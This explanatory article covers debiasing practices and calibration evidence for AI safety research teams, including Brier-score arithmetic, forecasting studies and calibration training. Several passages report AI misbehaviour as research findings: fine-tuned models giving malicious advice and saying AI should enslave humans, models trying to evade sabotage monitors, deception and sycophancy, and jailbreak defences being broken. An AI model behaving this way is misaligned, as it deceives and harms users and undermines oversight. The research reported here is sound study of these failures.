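# Which organizational debiasing practices reduce overconfidence in AI safety research teams

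## What is overconfidence, and how can a team tell whether it has been reduced?

Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgments than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it for decades in students, doctors, investors and military officers. It matters in AI safety because the companies and research groups that build AI systems also judge whether those systems are safe. Many of these judgments are about alignment methods, which are techniques meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend or to detect when it does not. Suppose a team says it is 90% sure that a method it developed works. It may well be right. But if the team has said "90%" about ten methods and only six worked, it has been overconfident, and anyone who relied on its estimates took a bigger risk than they knew.

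Organizations can choose from several remedies. Calibration training gives people practice at stating probabilities, with feedback or instruction on their errors. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies use to counter bias, for instance by comparing each piece of evidence with several rival hypotheses in a grid. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study using a test that both sides accept in advance. A devil's advocate deliberately argues against the group's favoured view, and a red team is assigned to find how a plan, system or argument fails. In an external review, people outside the organization examine its claims and evidence.

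Any of these might lead the team to say 60% instead of 90%, but whether that would be an improvement depends on what was wrong with the 90%.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. A student who thinks he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, when he got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is too much certainty in one's beliefs, and it usually shows up as too narrow a range. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time.

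A safety team could make all three errors. Suppose its alignment method is a monitor, a second AI model that watches the first for attempts at sabotage. Believing that the monitor catches 95% of attempts when it catches 70% is overestimation. Believing without good reason that it is better than rival labs' monitors is overplacement. Putting the catch rate between 93% and 97% when the evidence cannot rule out 60% is overprecision.

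These errors can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this as a sensible response to imperfect information, without appeal to vanity. People are unsure how well they did, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expected to score 5 but scored 3. If she gives equal weight to her expectation and her (accurate) gut feeling, she will guess 4, which is an overestimate. She knows even less about her classmates' performance, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. The same could happen to a team if alignment is harder than it expected, so a team's modesty about its standing among other labs is poor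 evidence that it isn't overestimating its own method.

If a team is too confident when it says "we are 90% sure it works," it is overrating both its performance (overestimation) and its knowledge (overprecision), and no analysis of that single number can separate the two. The team can better separate them by estimating how many of ten methods will work and how far off that estimate might be.

The wording of the question also matters. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs. On average, participants were 66% sure of being within ten pounds, but they were within ten pounds only 36% of the time. In a second study, other participants gave ranges that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true weight but contained it 69% of the time. Their ranges were too wide, so they were underconfident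 on much the same task. A team comparing its confidence before and after a premortem should therefore ask the question the same way both times.

### Scoring ten claims

One claim cannot show whether a team is overconfident. If the team gave a claim 90% and it turned out false, the team may just have been unlucky, since about one in ten such claims should be false. Testing for overconfidence takes a set of claims, and even ten is a small set. If a team gave 90% to each of ten claims and only six turned out true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Assuming the claims were independent and 90% was the right probability for each, six or fewer would turn out true only about one time in 80. But eight or fewer would turn out true about one time in four, so a team with eight true claims could easily have just been unlucky.

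Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Suppose a team gives each of a set of claims a 90% chance of being true, but only 60% are. The gap is 30 percentage points, which is realistic. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers surveys of nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. Statements that these officials gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time.

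The usual measure of such performance is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. A claim given 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if false. If six of ten such claims are true, the average is 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 a team would score by answering 50% to everything, and about the same as it would score by picking probabilities at random.

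Now suppose that the team responds to a warning about overconfidence by lowering its confidence in all ten claims to 60%. Its score improves to 0.24, and its calibration is perfect because 60% of the claims are true. But it still gives the same number to the methods that work and the methods that fail, so it couldn't tell a manager which four to drop. This is a bias shift, a uniform move towards less (or more) confidence with no better sense of which claims are wrong.

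Suppose instead that the team studies the claims one by one and gives 80% to the six true ones and 30% to the four false ones. Its average confidence is again 60%, but its score is 0.06. The team has improved its discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

The arithmetic behind this comes out clearly in a formula that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used to grade intelligence analysts:

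Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on the share of claims that are true, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other two terms come from grouping the claims by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of true claims. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share.

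| Probabilities for the ten claims | Average confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for the six true, 30% for the four false | 60% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

In the table, the team with by far the best score is worse calibrated than the team that says 60% to everything. The best-scoring team was underconfident, since all of its 80% claims were true and all of its 30% claims were false. This is no reason to prefer the other team. A team can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular claim, and one that aimed only for calibration could achieve it by learning what share of its claims turn out to be true and giving that probability every time.

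The two improvements also require different knowledge. To lower its confidence from 90% to 60% on every claim, the team only needs to learn that it is right less often than it thinks. Someone else can even make the adjustment. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suggest that agencies use analysts' track records to adjust their probabilities after the fact. To sort the true claims from the false ones, somebody has to learn something about the claims themselves.

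### When lower confidence is worse

A bias shift helps only a team that is already overconfident. A team that assigns 80% probability to each of ten claims, nine of which are true, is underconfident and has a Brier score of 0.10. If the warning that helped the overconfident team leads this one to lower its estimates to 60%, its score worsens to 0.18.

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a strategic intelligence unit. They found that the analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what would not, but were underconfident. When the researchers made the forecasts more extreme, turning 75% into 90% and 90% into certainty, the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Training these analysts to be less confident would have widened that gap.

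Mandel and Tetlock's main complaint about intelligence training is that agencies warn analysts against overconfidence and hardly mention underconfidence, as if the direction of the bias were known in advance. They argue that this probably makes analysts hedge more without thinking more. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) later found a shift of this kind among 70 analysts who took a commercial course.

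A plain bias shift can still be a real improvement, and an easy one to make. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 96% of the officials would have scored better by attaching less certainty to every judgment they made. However, those officials were answering a survey, while the underconfident analysts were writing reports for policy makers, and people may well be more careful with a forecast that somebody will act on. A safety team makes both sorts of judgment, quick hunches in the lab and considered statements in published documents. Its bias could differ between the two, so it has to measure the bias in each before trying to correct it.

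It is fair to object that overconfidence and underconfidence do unequal harm. Mandel and Barnes themselves think overconfidence usually does more damage in intelligence work, and the case looks stronger for AI, where false assurance could put a dangerous system into use and needless doubt mostly wastes time and money. But a team can act on that difference without distorting its probabilities. It can report the 90% it believes and require 99% before going ahead. If it lowers the number without saying so, decision-makers no longer know what the team believes, and may add a second safety margin or start to discount the team's doubts.

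### Four tests for a debiasing practice

A practice that claims to reduce overconfidence therefore has four separate questions to answer:

1. Does it lower stated confidence?
2. Does it improve calibration?
3. Does it improve discrimination?
4. Does it change what the team does?

The first test is the easiest to pass and the least informative. The team that went from 80% to 60% passed it but became worse calibrated, while the team that went from 90% to 60% became better calibrated but did not improve at discrimination. A team can also fail the test and still improve, if the practice raises confidence in the true claims as much as it lowers confidence in the false ones.

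To tell whether overconfidence has fallen, a team has to compare its confidence in the same claim before and after a debiasing practice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can choose between a strong claim held with less confidence ("the system poses no cyber risk") and a weaker claim held with more (the chance of harm above a certain size is at most a given percentage). A team that responds to criticism by weakening its claim may be acting sensibly, but the resulting change in its confidence doesn't show that its overconfidence has changed.

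The fourth question is about action rather than belief. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, distinguishes a judgment ("What do I think is true?") from a decision ("What should I do next?"). In its example, a product manager compares two designs without bias, then picks the worse one because the pay scheme rewards short-term results. Similarly, a safety team could become more doubtful after a red-team exercise but keep the same launch date.

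Even without bad incentives, the effect of lower confidence on a team's decisions depends on its threshold for acting. Suppose a team is judging ten methods, six of which work, and adopts any method it gives at least a 75% chance of working. If it gives every method 90%, it adopts all ten, including the four useless ones. If it gives every method 60%, it adopts none and misses the six that work. With a 50% threshold, it would adopt all ten in both cases, so lowering its confidence from 90% to 60% would not change its decisions. The team makes the right choice under both thresholds only if it gets better at telling the methods apart, for example by giving 80% to the six that work and 30% to the other four.

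### What a safety team makes claims about

So far, "the method works" has stood for any claim that eventually gets a yes-or-no answer. Safety teams make several kinds of claims, and some never get an answer.

The most convenient predictions to score are about whether an experiment will show an effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets up a benchmark of them. A forecaster sees an AI model, a dataset for fine-tuning it (further training on a narrower set of examples) and a type of misbehaviour. The forecaster then states the probability that the fine-tuning will produce a statistically significant increase in that misbehaviour, and someone runs the experiment. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour, so there are many outcomes to score. A research team could keep the same sort of record for its own experiments.

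A claim that a method works in general also covers models and situations that nobody has tried. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence for the general claim, and each check could have failed. But to score that claim, a team has to narrow it to one with a date and a measurement, such as a stated reduction in deception on the next model, and the score then applies only to the narrower claim.

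Claims that a model's risk is low are hard to check for overconfidence. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. A team can't calculate a Brier score for a verbal rating until someone assigns it a probability. Even then, if one team puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1% and another puts it at 5%, a year without a disaster would do little to show which estimate was better, because both teams thought that outcome likely.

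A claim about overall risk also combines many smaller judgments, and a team can be well calibrated on each of them but badly overconfident about the overall claim. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, and 90% confidence in each would justify only 48% confidence in the conclusion.

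A team can also become overconfident by treating tests that share an assumption as independent evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the end product of alignment research as an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated probability that the next AI system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If five reassuring tests all rest on the same mistaken assumption, together they may support the conclusion that the system is not scheming little more than one test would, even if every result is reported accurately.

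Few teams record the numbers needed to detect such mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured or quantified statements of uncertainty. The samples are tiny, and a single person coded the first one. Still, a paragraph on limitations cannot be checked against an outcome. A team that wants to know whether a premortem or red-teaming exercise helped will have to record its probabilities before and after it.

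## How well do researchers, including AI safety researchers, judge their own methods?

No published study seems to have asked safety researchers how likely their own methods were to work and then scored the answers. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from AI researchers predicting the results of other people's experiments and from people in other fields judging their own work.

Much of this evidence also isn't about overconfidence. Researchers who can't predict which method will work are overconfident only if they think they can. Studies that collect predictions without recording how sure people are of them measure only how accurate the predictions are.

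### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave AI researchers descriptions of pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Each pair came from a single conference paper that had tested both ideas, and the descriptions left out the results. The 25 researchers all worked on language models or related topics. Each judged pairs from one of five areas, including alignment, and about two-thirds had published in the area they judged. They typically spent nine minutes on a pair.

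Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

Forty-five pairs is a small test, though. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would score this low about one time in twelve. The pairs were also hard. Wen and colleagues trained an AI system for the same task, and it was right on 77% of their full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% of these 45. When they counted only the most accurate researcher in each area, the human score rose to 60.0%. But they chose those researchers after seeing the scores, which would make even guessers look better than chance.

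The researchers agreed with one another somewhat more than they would have by guessing. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, whereas five people flipping coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The researchers' shared judgment may not have helped them much, either. When the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, the complexity often misled them.

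All this is evidence of poor discrimination, but it doesn't measure calibration, because the researchers only had to name a winner, not say how confident they were. They were right 48.9% of the time, so they were almost perfectly calibrated if they would have put each answer at 50%, and badly overconfident if they would have said 80%.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, predict the results of six safety experiments. On average, 39.8% of the predictions were fully correct, 27.6% were partly correct and 32.6% were incorrect.

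### A result that researchers did not expect

One of the best-known findings in recent alignment research also came as a surprise. In 2025 a team that included Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment.

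Before publishing its results on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans's team surveyed researchers who didn't know what the team had found. The researchers rated how surprising each result would be in a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans. The blogger Zvi's post *On Emergent Misalignment* includes Evans's description of the survey, and Evans later called it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Neither account gives any numbers.

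After the paper came out, several people on Twitter said the result was obvious, but the survey let Evans answer that researchers had not expected it. Mixing the real results with invented ones also kept respondents from guessing which answer the team hoped for.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, treats the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment. That is a fair reading, but a gap in understanding is not the same as overconfidence. Even a well-calibrated researcher who gives each of twenty strange results a 5% chance should expect about one of them to occur. The respondents rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked.

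Emergent misalignment is well known because it was surprising, and people rarely write about experiments that turn out as expected. The example therefore shows that safety researchers can fail to foresee an important way for training to go wrong, but not how often they do.

### Optimism about effects

Social scientists have much better data on this from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies whose results aren't yet known and other people forecast the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had drawn 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

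On average, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects. But the average forecast was, in the paper's words, "quite predictive" of the actual effect, so as a group the forecasters had a decent sense of which treatments would have larger effects.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose forecasters expect three tutoring programmes to raise test scores by 4, 8 and 12 points, and the programmes actually raise them by 2, 4 and 6. The forecasters have ranked the programmes correctly but predicted twice the actual gain for each. Anyone who knew their record could correct the forecasts by halving them. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts in this way and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Mandel and Tetlock suggested a similar correction for intelligence agencies.

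Forecasters who were more confident tended to be less accurate. In a newsletter, the Social Science Prediction Platform described high confidence as "a warning sign rather than a signal of accuracy." This is a problem for any team that settles disagreements by listening to whoever seems surest. The result is also closer to a direct measurement of misplaced confidence than anything in the AI studies, since the forecasters said how much they trusted their own answers.

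Academics predicted study results slightly more accurately than non-academics, but experts in a study's own field were no more accurate than other academics. Some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others across studies. A company looking for someone to judge a new alignment method might therefore do better to pick a person with a good forecasting record than the person who has worked on similar methods longest. This is an extrapolation, because predicting the results of a field experiment on cash grants may require different knowledge from predicting how well a new way of training a language model will work.

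Another study suggests that scientists are especially optimistic about their own discipline. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists overestimate how well their field's interventions work, how much psychological effects matter and how often published psychology findings replicate. This may be because journals publish successes more readily than failures, which would give someone who learned the field from its papers too high an opinion of it. Alignment researchers also learn from published papers, so they could pick up the same bias even if they have never invented a method themselves.

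### Judging one's own method

Researchers probably judge a method less accurately when they invented it, and the closest thing to a direct test of this comes from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed 740 doctors and scientists leading clinical trials. Within seven months of registering a trial, its leader estimated how likely it was to succeed on its main outcome, to recruit enough patients and to finish on time. Once results were available, the researchers compared the leaders' Brier scores with the score for answering 50% every time.

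The leaders were too optimistic about the science as well as the logistics. The design has most of what a study of AI safety teams would need, because people gave numerical probabilities about their own work in advance, on questions that were later resolved. Its main weakness is that only 16.7% of the people contacted replied. Those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about their trials or interested in forecasting.

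The trial leaders were too optimistic about finishing on time, even though they had more control over this than over whether the drug worked and might reasonably have expected to be able to do something about a delay. An alignment team that says its monitor will be ready before the next model is making the same kind of prediction, which is easy to score.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of research on education programmes. Studies that a programme's developers had carried out or paid for found substantially larger benefits on average than independent studies did. In a 2019 draft, the benefits to students were 70% larger, according to *The dark side of education research*, a news article reposted by St. Cloud State University.

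According to the abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), Wolf and colleagues found evidence against one innocent explanation, that developers who pay for studies simply have more effective programmes.

Wolf did not think fraud explained most of the gap either. In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf said developers are proud of their products, believe in them and want a study that shows them at their best. Wolf also suspected that companies relabel a failed trial as a "pilot" and file it away.

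Leaving failed studies unpublished can badly distort the evidence, even if everyone is honest about the studies they do publish. Suppose a company runs five trials of a reading programme, and the pupils' scores change by −2, 0, 1, 3 and 8 points, an average gain of 2. If the company decides that the three weakest trials were pilots and leaves them out, the average gain becomes 5.5.

In this example, the company's staff might know that the true figure is about 2. The developer effect is a bias in the published evidence, and it can arise whether or not anyone's beliefs are biased. But it is likely to cause overconfidence in people who see only the published trials, and that may include the company's own staff a few years later. Alignment teams face the same temptation every time a training run goes badly and someone finds a bug in the setup. The bug is usually real, but the evidence becomes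 biased if nobody looks for bugs in the runs that went well.

### The record of broken defences

AI research also allows a comparison between developers and outsiders. Small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier misidentify what it shows. For years researchers have published defences against such changes, usually with tests in which the defence held up. Other researchers have then retested some of these defences.

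*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more from leading conferences and defeated them all. Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past twelve defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking chatbots. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but in the new tests, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

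The inventors didn't publish probabilities, but their overconfidence can be gauged by asking what probabilities would fit the record. The nine defences from 2018 are the best group to use, because the thirteen from 2020 were picked as instructive examples and their failure rate may not be typical. Suppose the inventors had been 90% sure that each of the nine would survive, and that this was the right probability. If the failures were independent, seven or more of the nine would fail about three times in a million. If the right probability were 50%, this would happen about one time in eleven.

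Many of the defences shared a weakness, so their failures weren't really independent, and all of them failing together was more likely than the calculation suggests. Even so, 90% looks far too high. It would be strange to publish a defence while giving it only a 50% chance of holding up, but some researchers may have done nearly that and regarded the paper as an invitation to try to break it.

In fairness to the inventors, a single successful attack can refute a claim of security, and they have to guess in advance what attackers will try. A test of average performance is easier to pass. But many claims in AI safety can also be refuted by a single successful attack. If a monitor is supposed to catch a model that is trying to avoid being caught, testing it against the attacks its inventors thought of will tend to overstate how well it works, so they should be less sure of it.

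Researchers sometimes miss a problem because they never considered it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans described models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could test for dangerous capabilities. The models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, and Evans said that the people using them to develop the next generation of models hadn't realised this. Those people may never have estimated the probability of such tendencies, in which case a calibration exercise would have had no estimate to correct.

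Outside tests could reveal more such cases, but few have been done in alignment research, apart from some recent reviews of AI companies' safety reports. Navaie checked a small sample of alignment papers for independent verification and found none.

### Saying more than one believes

We have assumed so far that researchers say what they think, but they may not. A researcher who tells a manager that her method is 90% likely to work might privately believe 75% and give the higher number to sound competent.

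In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant used four experiments and a survey of professional advisers to test whether people do this. In one experiment, 216 people recruited online each made ten predictions about stock prices. For each stock, they saw a year of monthly prices, predicted whether the next price would be above or below a certain level, and gave the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. They learned the answer before moving on to the next stock.

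Half of the participants made their predictions in private. The others were advisers, whose confidence was shown to a partner who could then pay for the prediction. Each purchase earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle. The partner was really an algorithm that Van Zant had based on the choices of earlier participants. For the first stock, the algorithm was more likely to hire confident advisers. After that, when an adviser had been wrong, each extra percentage point of confidence cut the odds of being hired for the next stock by 5%. When the adviser had been right, extra confidence made no difference, so overall advisers did best by being modest.

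Across both groups, people were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time. The advisers were more overconfident than the people who answered in private, and they still were on the tenth stock, after nine rounds in which boasting had lost them business. People in the private group became less overconfident after a wrong answer and advisers didn't, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

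In Van Zant's other experiments, advisers deliberately expressed more confidence than their private beliefs implied when they knew others would judge their competence and it was in their interest to look competent. Neither self-deception nor a desire to be helpful explained the inflated confidence.

Calibration training teaches people how confident they should be, but it doesn't help when someone already knows and reports a different number. Suppose a researcher is 75% confident but tells her manager 90%. She takes a course, and her private confidence falls to the correct 60%. She still has the same reason to overstate it to her manager. If she adds 15 points again, she will report 75%. If she thinks a competent person would say 90%, she will still report 90%, and the course will have made no visible difference.

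Advisers in Van Zant's experiment received immediate feedback on every answer, which many calibration courses rely on, but showed no sign of responding to it. The experiment did not include any training.

Showing off explained little of the overconfidence in this experiment. Van Zant's averages imply that the advisers were only about three percentage points more confident than the private group, whose confidence was about 26 points above its accuracy. Some of that 26-point gap reflects the task, because nobody could do much better than chance and the scale didn't allow answers below 50%. But that still left plenty of overconfidence for training to address.

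The share could be larger at an AI company. The advisers were playing for raffle tickets, while a researcher presenting a safety method may have a promotion, a year's funding or a model's launch date at stake. However, the advisers had to work out from ten noisy rounds that overconfidence was hurting them, and those who got the clearest signals were no longer clearly more overconfident than the private group. A company that openly scored its researchers' forecasts for years, and told them so, would give them a much clearer signal than the advisers got.

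A company can test whether its researchers are overconfident or only sound that way in meetings. Before a project review, it can collect each researcher's probability estimate in private, with a promise that nobody will use it to judge them, and then compare it with the estimate they give in the meeting. If the two match and are too high, training might help. If the private estimate is reasonable but the public one isn't, the company needs to change what it rewards in the meeting.

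## Does calibration training work?

Calibration training is meant for people whose private estimates are too high. In most trials it has made participants less confident, which helps those who were overconfident. There is much less evidence that it teaches people which of their judgments to doubt.

### Inside a course

Kelly and Mandel tested Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course that any company can buy from the consultancy Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours.

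Trainees begin with a test of general knowledge. Half of the questions are true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus." Trainees answer each one and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For the other half, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. They then see the correct answers and check whether their accuracy matched their confidence. Someone who averaged 80% confidence on ten true-or-false questions should have got about eight right, and about nine in ten of the ranges should contain the answer.

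Next, trainees learn the equivalent bet test, a way to find out how sure they are. Suppose a researcher says she is 90% sure that a monitor will catch at least half of the sabotage attempts in tomorrow's test. She imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if she is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% sure. She lowers her number, lowers the wheel's odds to match, and repeats this until she has no preference. For a 90% range, she tests each end separately against a wheel that pays 95% of the time. She bets that the true value is above the low end, then that it is below the high end, and moves each end until she has no preference between that bet and the wheel.

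The bet is useful for someone who says "90%" as a figure of speech, but someone who mistakenly believes she would win nine times in ten needs to see the test results to learn that she is overconfident.

The instructors also ask trainees to assume that each answer is wrong and explain why, like a premortem done alone. For ranges, trainees learn to start extremely wide and then narrow, because most people who start with a narrow range don't widen it enough. They take five more tests and adjust their confidence using the feedback after each one.

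The later tests include 20 ranges, and the instructors tell anyone whose ranges contain fewer than 14 of the answers that they are probably overconfident. This standard is lenient enough that a noticeably overconfident researcher could meet it. A perfectly calibrated person would fall below 14 only about once in 400 attempts, but someone whose "90%" ranges contain the answer 75% of the time would still reach 14 about four times in five.

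### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university research group that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers forecast world events, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Its leaders randomly assigned only some of the volunteers to receive training.

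The training took no more than an hour. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to use a statistical model where a good one existed. It warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short test with feedback.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in each of the study's four years.

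*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examines confidence in almost 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made during the competition's first three years. Some people forecast alone, while others belonged to teams of about 15 who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning online. The paper compares the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

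| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overconfidence across the tournament was about 3 points according to the paper's summary, and teamwork and training together reduced it to about 1. For people working alone, an hour of training cut overconfidence by more than half, and the benefit lasted through a forecasting season of about nine months. Roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and a third from being right more often, so the training may have done more than lower people's confidence. An earlier paper from the project, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), also reported that training improved calibration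 and discrimination.

This training could plausibly improve discrimination because how often similar events have happened is information about the claim itself, and it differs from one claim to the next. In the last year of the tournament, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tag their written explanations with the principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparisons with similar past events were more accurate, while the lessons on political science showed no benefit. The correlation may not be causal, since questions with good historical comparisons may be easier. An alignment team could still use the same method. Before giving a 90% chance that a technique that works on a small model will work on a larger one, it could count how many of its earlier techniques did.

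Even the project's untrained forecasters were far less overconfident than the national security officials described earlier, whose 90% claims were true 57% of the time. The forecasting website made people divide 100% among the possible outcomes. Forecasters could revise their estimates at any time, and they knew the project would score them and rank them on a leaderboard. Trained and untrained forecasters all had these advantages, so the trial can't show how much each one helped. A team that copied only the one-hour course might get a different result.

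Practice alone did not seem to be enough. Moore and colleagues found that people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one. The forecasters also did not learn to avoid complete certainty. Outcomes they gave a 100% chance happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes they gave 95%.

### Did training improve forecasts or the choice of questions?

Forecasters in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when, which could make some of them look better than they were. Suppose two equally good forecasters predict an election. One makes her forecast three months ahead, and the other waits until the night before, when the polls have made the result fairly clear. The second will probably get a better score.

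Forecasts in this tournament became much more accurate as questions neared closing. Moore and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. That is a larger proportional improvement than training achieved. Chang and colleagues compared forecasters' scores within each question, which partly corrects for some people choosing easier questions. But each score covered only the days on which a person had a forecast in place, so people who forecast late could still have an advantage.

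*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model that estimates people's underlying ability from their answers. With controls for factors such as question choice and timing, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or, in some analyses, became harms.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that training makes people better forecasters. It may also affect the finding about overconfidence. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, so if trained people picked easier ones, that could explain some of their better calibration.

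Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, disagrees. She argues in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills an accurate forecaster must have. If so, removing their effects removes part of what the training was supposed to improve. The training in the tournament's third year advised people to choose questions on which they had an advantage.

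Mellers proposed a joint test with Hauenstein and colleagues. Everyone would answer the same questions during the same period, and the researchers would vary only training and teamwork. If trained people still did better, question choice and timing could not explain the difference. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, lists the test as a funded proposal. No results appear to have been published.

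For an AI safety team, the proposed test matters more than the original tournament. A team that has to decide whether a monitor is good enough for next month's launch can't switch to an easier question or wait until the answer is obvious. Mellers's argument would be stronger at a company where researchers could say "we don't know yet" and postpone the launch. Knowing when to postpone is a valuable skill, but it differs from giving better probabilities for a fixed set of questions.

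### Lower confidence or better judgment?

Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* tested a much shorter kind of training. The study collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials. In one part, Friedman randomly assigned 689 people to read a briefing before answering questions and 643 to answer without one. The briefing showed how overconfident earlier officials had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty. People spent an average of two minutes reading it.

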